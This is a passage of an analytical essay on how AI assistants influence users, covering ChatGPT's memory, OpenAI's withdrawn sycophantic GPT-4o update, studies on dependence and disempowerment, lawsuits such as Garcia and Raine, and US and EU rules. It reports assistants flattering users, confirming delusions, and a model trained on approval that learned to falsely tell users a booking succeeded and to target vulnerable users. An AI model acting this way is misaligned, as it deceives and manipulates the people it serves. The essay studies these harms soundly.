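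Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 conversations to estimate how much each possible reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the assistant drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest estimate. This made open-source models 2.32 percentage points more persuasive, and commercial models only about 0.63 points more persuasive. The estimates helped on average, but they may not have been accurate for any one person.

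### What ChatGPT remembers

ChatGPT's first memory system wrote notes during a conversation, mostly when the user gave a strong cue, such as asking it to remember a trip to Singapore in July. These notes became outdated. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process called "dreaming", which picks out things to remember from past chats. A new version in June 2026 also updates memories as time passes. Paying subscribers in the United States got it first, and free users were due to get it within weeks, according to Gangwar (2026), in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*.

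OpenAI's own tests suggest that ChatGPT's memory improved greatly between 2025 and 2026. Factual recall rose from 67.9 to 82.8 per cent and adherence to users' preferences from 55.3 to 71.3 per cent, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. Following a preference isn't always good for the user, though, since some people would prefer never to hear criticism.

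ChatGPT's memory can draw on current and archived chats, files and connected apps. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory that came from it, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. According to a guide by AI Toolbox, checked in late September 2026, users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, tell it not to mention something again, or switch memory off, though some controls haven't reached every plan and region. A temporary chat creates no memories, but it can still use existing ones unless the user chooses otherwise at the start.

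A summary in plain English is easier to check than a feed's user model. But the summary may not include everything that memory can use, as Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* also notes. A user who finds nothing about her divorce in the summary can't be sure that it won't affect the answers.

Stored context can also protect people. OpenAI has introduced "safety summaries", which help ChatGPT recognise a risk of self-harm or violence that becomes clear only over time. In internal tests, users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries, which suggests that, at least in this case, watching for vulnerable users didn't make the product worse for everyone else.

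### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or users' interests. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

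The problem began in training. OpenAI scores a model's responses with several reward signals, based on things like accuracy, safety and whether users like the response, and trains the model to give high-scoring responses more often. For this update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thinks this signal, together with changes to memory and fresher data, weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

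An example with invented scores shows how this can happen even if both signals are reasonable.

| Answer | Main signal | User ratings | Total if ratings count for 20% | Total if ratings count for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 8 | 5 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Flattering | 6 | 9 | 6.6 | 7.5 |

Once user ratings make up more than a third of the total, the flattering answer overtakes the candid one, even if nobody decided to reward flattery.

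OpenAI then tested the model. It generally did well on standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide whether to release it measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluations and A/B tests and released the update.

It completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

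The A/B tests were a poor check because they measured approval, and the model had just been trained to get more of it. OpenAI could also have foreseen the problem. Its staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its research on emotional reliance wasn't yet part of the release process. But the company reversed the update within days and explained its mistake in public, whereas Facebook gave angry reactions extra weight for years. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it reported no test that separated the effects of the three changes.

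Later research by Meta suggests that human ratings don't always favour flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three public datasets in which people chose between AI responses. On Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote between models, users preferred the more agreeable response in 28.4 per cent of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 19.8 per cent. In Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries to capture diverse values, the figures were almost equal, at 15.8 and 14.3 per cent.

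The collections differed most when the user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter. In those cases, the more agreeable response had a 23.4-point advantage on Chatbot Arena and a 2.3-point disadvantage in Community Alignment. Flattery therefore seems to depend on who rates the responses and what a company asks the raters. OpenAI's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings came from ordinary users, as the Chatbot Arena votes did, which fits OpenAI's account of what went wrong.

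### What companies have measured in real use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) describes a four-week trial that OpenAI and MIT ran with 981 people. Participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people at the end of the trial, even after the researchers adjusted for differences at the start.

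But the participants chose how long to talk. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more for that reason. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but without a group that used no chatbot, the researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or something like the season was responsible. The trial also provides little evidence about very heavy users. Average use was 5.32 minutes a day, barely above the minimum, and even the heaviest user averaged under half an hour.

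The random assignment gives better evidence about design. People assigned the expressive voice used ChatGPT for 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 for the neutral voice and 4.35 for text. People with either voice were also less dependent than text users who spent the same time on it. This second comparison is weaker because the voice affected how long people used ChatGPT, so text and voice users with equal times may have been different kinds of people.

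OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users showed signs of distress or attachment in a given week. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users by then, according to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), so even a small percentage of users was many people.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million |
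|---|---|---|
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |

The groups overlap, and OpenAI warns that its system flags some people wrongly. Suppose 0.10 per cent of users are attached, and the system flags nine-tenths of them but also 0.06 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 0.15 per cent of all users, and two in five of those would be false alarms.

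The figures also don't show that ChatGPT caused any of the distress, since people in a crisis may turn to it for help. They do show that OpenAI knows roughly how many users may be at risk. Because it gets the figures by classifying conversations, it also has a good idea of which conversations to look at. OpenAI estimated that an update had cut undesirable responses about emotional reliance by around 80 per cent, and it promised to make reliance part of its standard tests for future models. The estimate covers only ChatGPT's answers, and finding out whether users became less reliant would need a survey.

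In a broader Anthropic study, Sharma and colleagues, two of them at the company, used AI models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, so that researchers didn't have to read them. They call a person disempowered if she ends up with false beliefs, value judgements that aren't really her own, or actions that don't fit her values. They found a severe risk of false beliefs in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. They found a moderate or severe risk of any of the three in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software.

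Some conversations showed signs that the harm had already happened. Users appeared to adopt distorted beliefs in about 0.048 per cent of the sample (roughly 720 conversations) and to act against their own values in about 0.018 per cent (roughly 270). Conversations most often put users' beliefs at risk through sycophantic agreement. Claude told some users who believed they were victims of organised stalking that this was "CONFIRMED". Other users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, then came back to say "it wasn't me".

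Users gave conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment more thumbs-up than average. Ratings were still above average when users had gone on to adopt a false belief, but far below average when they had acted on advice and regretted it. A company can therefore use ratings to detect harm that users notice, but not a false belief that they still hold, which is a serious problem if it trains on those ratings. In a separate test, a model of the kind Anthropic uses to score answers in training neither strongly encouraged nor discouraged disempowering answers.

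The study examined single conversations, so it could miss regret that came later or harm that built up over months. The risks became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues couldn't say why. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude.

### Learning to manipulate the few

About six months before OpenAI's failure, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that training on users' approval could produce behaviour worse than flattery. The team included two of the researchers who had proposed penalising feeds for changing people's tastes. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

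In one setting, users wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rated the model highly for giving it, so the model learned to encourage them. In another, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to tell them the booking had gone through.

The researchers then had only 2 per cent of the users in the first setting reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It did so even when the information didn't describe them as gullible. The training didn't change the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, presumably because the tests contained few cues like those that triggered the harmful encouragement.

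Safeguards helped less than the researchers expected. Mixing in safety data made little difference, even when it was three-quarters of the training material. Filtering out harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the model switched from lying to talking users out of their trips.

The users were programs, and the researchers had decided which of them would reward harm, so the result, like Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, doesn't show how often such opportunities exist among real people. The models were also small and are now old. But the experiment shows how ordinary testing can miss harm. If a company looked only at ratings, 98 per cent of users would seem unaffected and 2 per cent would seem happier.

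### Whether a richer user model means more influence

An assistant that knows more about a user often agrees with her more. When Jain and colleagues gave models a memory profile of each student, overly agreeable personal advice became 45 per cent more likely from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 per cent more likely from Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 per cent more likely from GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 didn't change significantly.

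Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with invented users and found something similar. Adding the user's profile just before a question made models 6.97 percentage points more likely to agree when they should have objected. A conversation with a different invented user also increased agreement, which suggests part of the effect comes from chatting about personal matters rather than from knowing the particular user.

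There is only weak evidence that personal information helps an assistant change someone's mind, which is different from agreeing with her. Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with models that were trying to persuade them. In some conversations the model had the person's starting opinion and her reasons for it, sometimes along with nine facts about her, such as her age and party. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 percentage points to the persuasive effect, and no method of personalising added more than one point. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence raised the effect much more, from 8.34 to 10.60 points.

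In one of the experiments, more than a third of the opinion change remained a month later, so assistants can have a lasting influence on people even with little information about them. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. On this evidence, how a company trains and instructs its assistant matters far more than the information the assistant has about the user.

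As in the deactivation experiments, the average could hide a large effect on a few people. If personal information had added 20 points for 2 per cent of participants and nothing for the rest, the average would have been 0.4 points, almost exactly what the researchers found. Nothing in the results suggests that this happened, but Williams and colleagues' model did produce this pattern.

Sycophancy has a mixed effect on judgement. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 people to make decisions such as how much money to share with someone else or how to invest. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone, some after talking to an ordinary chatbot, and some after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot offered 63 per cent more arguments for a person's leaning than against it, yet people who had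 leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together. They also became more accurate on questions with a correct answer.

The chatbot moved people's choices, mostly towards each other's, although 82.3 per cent of the 249 researchers surveyed had predicted that it would push people further apart. The more sycophantic version pulled people together less, but it didn't push them apart compared with deciding alone. Conlon and Schwardmann think that even a flattering answer contained enough useful information to outweigh the flattery. These results are good evidence that ordinary assistants don't lock people into their first impulse, but they are also evidence that assistants influence what people choose.

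Personal quarrels may be different. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic assistant were less willing to repair it than people who used a non-sycophantic one. The sycophantic assistant mentioned the other person less often, but participants trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the comparison doesn't show how either group would have behaved without AI. They also cite evidence that when people try to discover a hidden rule, AI may strengthen confirmation bias, the habit of looking for support for what one already thinks. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gave 557 people such a task and compared a chatbot that confirmed their guesses with one that challenged them.

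The studies seem to disagree about whether people like flattery, since Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) suggests an explanation. Its participants rated an objective assistant lower for respect than an ordinary one, but rated the ordinary and sycophantic versions about the same. The objective assistant scored 3.66 and the very sycophantic one 4.47. People may dislike getting less flattery than they are used to without wanting more. If so, companies have little commercial reason to make assistants more sycophantic, but they also have a commercial reason not to make them less so. Participants' confidence in their opinions rose by similar amounts whichever version they used.

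Hackenburg and colleagues' models had at most a short statement and a few facts about each person, far less than ChatGPT may have after a year of conversations about someone's work, health and marriage. A company could test the effect of that much information by turning memory off for six months for some volunteers, chosen at random, and then comparing the two groups' opinions, reliance on the assistant and satisfaction with their decisions. Users can already turn off ChatGPT's memory, so the test would need little new engineering.

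## How courts and lawmakers treat harm from assistants

The law firm that represented K.G.M. against Meta and YouTube also sues the makers of chatbots. In October 2024 the firm and the Tech Justice Law Project, an advocacy group, filed what they describe as the first American wrongful-death suit against an AI company. As in the social media cases, the claims included defective design, failure to warn and deception. But the company's chatbot had written the words that allegedly did the harm, so the company couldn't attribute them to another user.

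### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The suit was about Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida. In April 2023 he began using Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional people, celebrities and professionals. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted within a couple of months, left his basketball team and wrote that he couldn't go a day without a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. A therapist who didn't know about the app blamed social media. Sewell killed himself in February 2024.

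Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. They replied that the app was a service, not a product, and that its output was protected speech. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* proceed. Judges assume at this stage that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't show that the app caused Sewell's death.

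Strict product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. Courts generally don't treat ideas as products, and had refused to do so in a case about a video game that allegedly inspired a stabbing. But a Florida court had treated Lyft's app as a product when a plaintiff claimed it had distracted the driver who hit them. Conway followed the same distinction, allowing Garcia to sue over defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks and the chatbots' human mannerisms (they said "Uhm" and appeared to type), but not over the ideas the chatbots expressed.

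Sycophancy is hard to place on either side of that line. Training instills the tendency across all of a model's answers, so it looks like a design defect, but a jury can see it only in particular sentences. Conway also reasoned that Sewell's harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects. That makes sense for the lack of age checks, which might have kept him off the app, but human mannerisms don't explain why a chatbot would talk to a child about suicide.

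On free speech, Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, much as a beer seller had once been allowed to assert the rights of young male customers. But at that stage she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech. The company had compared its chatbots to video game characters without explaining why words strung together by a language model express anything. She also cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who questioned in her *Moody* opinion whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves a decision to an AI model.

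FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by a free speech group, calls this analysis "cursory" and points out that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. The criticism has some merit, because a reader can get an idea from a paragraph no matter what produced it, and Conway had just accepted that readers have rights of their own. But she left open whether the output was speech, and ruling that it was would not have excused the missing age checks.

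Two of the claims turned partly on what the defendants knew. For negligence, Conway relied on allegations that they were aware of the risks when they released the app. Google faced a stricter test, because aiding someone else's wrongdoing requires actual knowledge. Garcia alleged that Google's researchers had studied the dangers of LaMDA, a chatbot model Character.AI's founders had developed there, and that Google had refused to release it in 2021, citing its safety policies. Google then supplied the specialised computing that Character.AI ran on. In *Taamneh*, by contrast, Twitter had offered Islamic State the same service as everyone else. If the allegations are true, Google's caution about LaMDA is evidence that it knew the risks when it helped another company launch a similar product.

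The parties never tested this at trial. A court filing on 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character.AI, its founders and Google, according to Duffy in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The defendants also settled four other cases. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, as JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports. The earlier ruling doesn't bind other courts, and Goldman had warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs "false hope".

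### Raine v. OpenAI and the cases that followed

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued that August, and their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), includes claims for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. They allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their argument that OpenAI could have ended the conversations, since it already blocked users who asked for copyrighted material.

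If the Raines are right, OpenAI's systems had identified a particular boy in danger, which is much more specific than knowing that a small percentage of users are at risk. That wouldn't mean any employee knew about him, but a company that builds software to detect self-harm can hardly say it had no way of finding out.

OpenAI replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. He had told the chatbot that he'd had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). His history doesn't settle the negligence claim, because California law requires only that the company's negligence was a substantial factor in his death. The referrals show that a safeguard was working to some extent, but they also suggest that the system detected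 the danger more than 100 times while the conversations continued.

More suits followed that autumn. In February 2026, the Superior Court of California's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought 12 suits together in San Francisco. The Raines' suit was among them, though they had objected. The order also paused arguments about whether the complaints were legally sound until a coordinating judge took over, which postponed any decision on whether ChatGPT is a product or its output is speech.

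The plaintiffs who asked for this blame several design choices for making users dependent:

- a memory that "stockpiled intimate personal details"
- human-like mannerisms that suggest empathy
- heightened sycophancy
- a tendency to prolong conversations
- availability at any hour.

The evidence for these claims is uneven. OpenAI has admitted that one update made ChatGPT more sycophantic, and in separate tests, memory profiles made some models agree with users more. But OpenAI's published figures don't show what caused users' symptoms, so they don't establish the plaintiffs' claim that chatbots "can cause psychosis."

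By July 2026 there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). One filed in October concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. His father told KQED that ChatGPT had led Mathias to believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*). His father describes a changed belief, but the injury claimed in the lawsuit is Mathias's death. The families were still in court in December.

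Several cases involve adults. A bank acting for the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself, alleges that ChatGPT "eagerly accepted every seed" of his delusions, according to Courthouse News. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a related suit just because the state case was under way. The ruling didn't address whether OpenAI was liable.

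The same month, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account suspended until at least 6 May. His former girlfriend said ChatGPT had fuelled his delusions about her, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). A court can order this kind of suspension only when someone has identified the dangerous user, which is much easier when the harm involves an assistant's account than when it comes from the general risk of a feed.

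### The states' lawsuits

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the October suits mainly accuse the company of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful. The states cite whistleblowers' warnings and an unkept promise to devote more computing power to safety research. They also describe sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as ways to raise engagement and make users dependent.

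OpenAI's public account of its sycophantic update makes it easy to prove that the company knew about the problem from late April 2025, but harder to argue that it hid the problem afterwards. The states therefore need evidence of what staff knew before the release, or of other risks that OpenAI did not disclose.

Most of their examples concern violence, suicide, delusions or dangerous medical advice. But they also allege harm to users' critical thinking, which is closer to a lasting change in how ordinary adults think. If their deception laws resemble New Mexico's, they may not have to prove this harm occurred.

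### Who provided the words

Section 230 covers only information that someone else provided, and it treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as its provider. A language model composes its answers, so its maker is normally responsible for them at least in part. Writing the prompt doesn't make the user the only author, even if a company argues that the prompt shaped the answer.

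The defence may survive where an assistant passes on other people's words. If ChatGPT quotes a false accusation from a web page, OpenAI can argue that the page's author provided the information. But if ChatGPT's summary changes "questioned by police" to "convicted", the error is OpenAI's own. Characters designed by users are a harder case, though Garcia alleged that even these relied mainly on Character.AI's programming and training data.

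Without Section 230, plaintiffs have less need to separate a product's design from its content. But product liability law still requires it, as *Garcia* showed, and the First Amendment may too. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, a victim's widow says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. She has argued that the First Amendment doesn't shield OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

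OpenAI also says that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A similar argument about foreseeability ended the Buffalo cases. But a private conversation can reveal more about a person's plans than a viewing history, so whether OpenAI could have foreseen the shooting may depend on what the gunman typed.

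The free speech defence would be much stronger if a user complained only that an assistant had changed her mind. If she asks about immigration, gets an accurate answer and votes differently, a court that made the company pay damages would be punishing persuasion. The defence is little help to a company that lied about its safety testing, because the Constitution gives false advertising much less protection.

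### American rules for companion chatbots

Lawmakers have mostly concentrated on self-harm and children. The table shows how far the main rules and proposals reach beyond that.

| Rule | People protected | Main concern | Does it cover changes in adults' tastes or views? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law, in force since November 2025 | All users | Self-harm; mistaking a chatbot for a person | No |
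| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | All users, with extra rules for minors | Suicide and self-harm; sexual material shown to minors | No |
| EU AI Act, manipulation ban, in force since February 2025 | Everyone | Manipulation likely to cause significant harm | Only above that threshold |
| EU Digital Services Act, applied to ChatGPT | Everyone | Systemic risks, including to wellbeing and elections | Possibly views, but not tastes |
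| EU KIDS Act, proposed in September 2026 | Minors | Designs that encourage compulsive use | No |

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to answer questions about companion chatbots. The companies included Character Technologies, Meta, OpenAI and Google's parent, Alphabet. The agency asked how they make money from engagement, and how they measure, test and monitor harm to children and teenagers before and after release. It issued the orders under its power to study industries, so they didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law. Such an inquiry can reveal internal evidence without a leak or a lawsuit, but a company can provide little evidence about an effect it has never measured.

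New York's law defines an AI companion as a system that retains information from earlier conversations, asks unprompted questions about emotions and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. The operator must have a protocol for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. It must also remind users at least every three hours of continued use that they aren't talking to a person. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, or about $5.5 million for a year of violations.

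California's SB 243 also requires operators to have a protocol on suicide and self-harm, and to disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it is human. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must suggest a break every three hours and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit material. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The extra rules for minors apply only if the operator knows that a user is a minor, so, like the federal children's privacy law, they give companies a reason not to find out.

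A reminder that a chatbot isn't human probably does little about flattery, since people can enjoy a compliment from something they know is a machine. A stricter California bill, AB 1064, would have prohibited offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably put validating a child's beliefs ahead of accuracy or safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 because he feared it might amount to a ban on children using the technology. In 2026, Washington State legislators took up a narrower version of the idea in House Bill 2225, which targets techniques such as excessive praise meant to prolong a minor's use.

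As introduced in autumn 2025, two federal bills would have gone further. The AI LEAD Act would have classed AI systems as products, settling one of the main questions in *Garcia*. The GUARD Act would have banned companion chatbots for minors. The New Mexico order restricting Meta's chatbots is the clearest example of a court setting such rules itself, though Meta has said it will appeal.

### The European rules

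Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if three other conditions are met. The technique must aim to materially distort a person's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. And this must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them, another person or a group. A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

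A regulator doesn't have to prove that the company wanted to distort anyone's behaviour, because the effect is enough. But a company could argue that flattery that came from training on users' ratings was not "purposefully" manipulative. That argument would be much less convincing if the company had measured the flattery and decided to keep it.

The harm threshold excludes most of the changes that recommendation systems and assistants might cause in healthy adults. An assistant that deceived someone into giving up essential medicine could meet it, but one that changed their taste in films or a political opinion probably would not. It is less clear whether small losses would meet it. If an assistant manipulated a million people into each spending an extra €5 a month, they would lose €60 million a year in total but only €60 each. The Act's reference to groups might cover this, but the Act gives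 no figure.

The Digital Services Act has no such threshold for each person. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first time it had applied the Act's strictest duties to a chatbot. ChatGPT's search function had about 159 million monthly users in the EU, well over the threshold for designation, according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026). OpenAI will have the same duties as the largest platforms on risk assessment, audits and access for researchers.

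The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026) gives the deadline for the extra duties as January 2027, four months after the Commission notified the companies. Hajdari gives it as the end of November. On the Commission's timetable, the duties don't yet apply at the end of 2026.

Once they do, OpenAI may have to consider whether ChatGPT's answers shift adults' political views, as platforms may have to for their feeds. It is less clear how rules written for feeds apply to ChatGPT's memory. The duty to offer an alternative to profiling covers recommendations, and a personalised answer may not count as a recommendation.

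The designation also depends on ChatGPT's ability to search the web. A companion app that doesn't search the web or publish users' posts could fall outside these duties, even if its users become strongly attached to it.

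## How far the reasoning carries over to assistants

What a company owes an ordinary adult whose mind its assistant changes is still mainly a moral question. The moral case against platforms rested on four premises, about causation, the company's knowledge, its control over the effect and users' choice. Some are easier to establish for an assistant and others are harder.

### Causation

The maker of an assistant can't say, as a social media company can, that somebody else wrote the words. But users steer a conversation much more than they steer a feed. Sharma and colleagues had AI models summarise 7,200 Claude conversations with a moderate or severe risk of giving the user false beliefs. Typically, the user asked Claude to confirm something, Claude did, and the user then used the answer to support a bigger claim. Most of the conversations escalated, and users rarely checked the belief against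 anything else.

The user is therefore part of the cause, but so is the training that made the model agree. A company can test its own contribution by taking a real conversation up to the user's last message and having an earlier version of the model answer it. If the earlier version questions the user's claim and the current one confirms it, the update probably made the difference. The test can't extend much beyond one reply, because the user would have written something else after a different answer, and it can't show what the user would have come to believe.

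It also matters what the user wanted. A user who asks for a story in which he is a prophet has chosen the fiction, but one who sincerely asks whether he is a prophet has chosen only the subject and hasn't asked for a false answer.

### Knowledge

A company can search its users' conversations for signs of influence, as Sharma and colleagues did. A small model discarded conversations with no apparent risk, such as routine technical work, and a larger one graded the rest on four levels from "none" to "severe". More than 95 per cent of the larger model's grades were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test, since a model that graded every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human grade except "severe". The small model discarded slightly more than a tenth of the conversations the team wanted to keep.

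By the study's estimates, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that carry a severe risk of false beliefs and 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user. The software behind such estimates, like the software behind OpenAI's figures on distress, can also flag individual users.

In May 2025, ChatGPT spent weeks persuading a man called Allan Brooks that the fate of the world depended on him. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, went through over a million words of transcripts. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. Like the alleged flags on Adam Raine's messages, these flags don't prove that any employee knew in time, but they suggest that the company could have found out about Brooks in particular.

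An assistant might even predict its effect on a user while composing an answer. Whether the company knows depends on where that prediction is recorded. Some of OpenAI's models reason in hidden messages before they answer, according to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models. If a model wrote in one of those messages that a certain phrase would persuade the user, OpenAI would have a record it could search. A prediction that exists only in the model's internal numbers may be impossible to find. It would be unfair to blame a company for missing it, unless the company had trained the model to make such predictions or had a practical way to read them.

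Outsiders can find out much less about assistants than about social media feeds. They can study a feed by collecting the public posts it shows, but only the user and the company can see a conversation, as Belli (2026) points out in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*. Researchers have to ask users to donate their transcripts.

### Control

Retraining changes an assistant's behaviour for every user at once. In October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), the update reduced answers that fell short of the company's standards for responding to users in distress by 65 to 80 per cent. The comparison was with a version from mid-August, so the improvement took about seven weeks.

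The following month, OpenAI made ChatGPT warmer and more conversational. Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) notes that the company had just published its estimate of how many users showed signs of heightened attachment. OpenAI was evidently aware of the risk, though nobody has shown that the warmer version increased attachment.

A platform accused of changing its users can at least offer them a feed with the newest posts first. An assistant has no equivalent, because every answer emphasises something, and even a refusal may discourage the user from an idea. A company can't train a model to have no influence, so a critic has to specify which influence the company should have removed. Flattery and false certainty are good candidates, since the company can train a model to do less of both and still give useful answers.

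### Choice

People who ask for advice usually want the answer to influence them, so their consent is stronger than that of someone who opens a feed. Sharma and colleagues don't treat deferring to an assistant as harmful in itself. They compare it to seeing a doctor, who controls access to prescriptions and much of what patients understand about their health. Medicine deals with that power partly by training doctors in ethics and insisting on patients' autonomy.

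Patients know roughly what a doctor is for, but users see little of what shapes an assistant's answers. OpenAI acknowledges in its rules that users may not know about instructions that the company or an app's developer has added to a conversation, or when the model has lost the beginning of a long conversation. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) argues that chatbots' design gives users an illusion of high agency. Belli adds that ChatGPT already shows advertisements to some users, and asks what it might advertise to someone who has just told it a secret.

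A user who asks for advice is therefore consenting to an honest attempt at advice, but not to an answer that serves some other purpose she can't see, such as keeping her subscribed.

### Whether to leave a job

Suppose a woman has talked to an assistant for eight months. Its memory includes her complaints about her manager, the four months her savings would last, and her regret at walking out of her previous job. She asks whether she should resign, hoping for a yes. Without its advice, she is equally likely to resign or stay. The assistant predicts that she is 80 per cent likely to resign if its answer opens with how unhappy she is, and 20 per cent likely if it opens with her savings and that regret.

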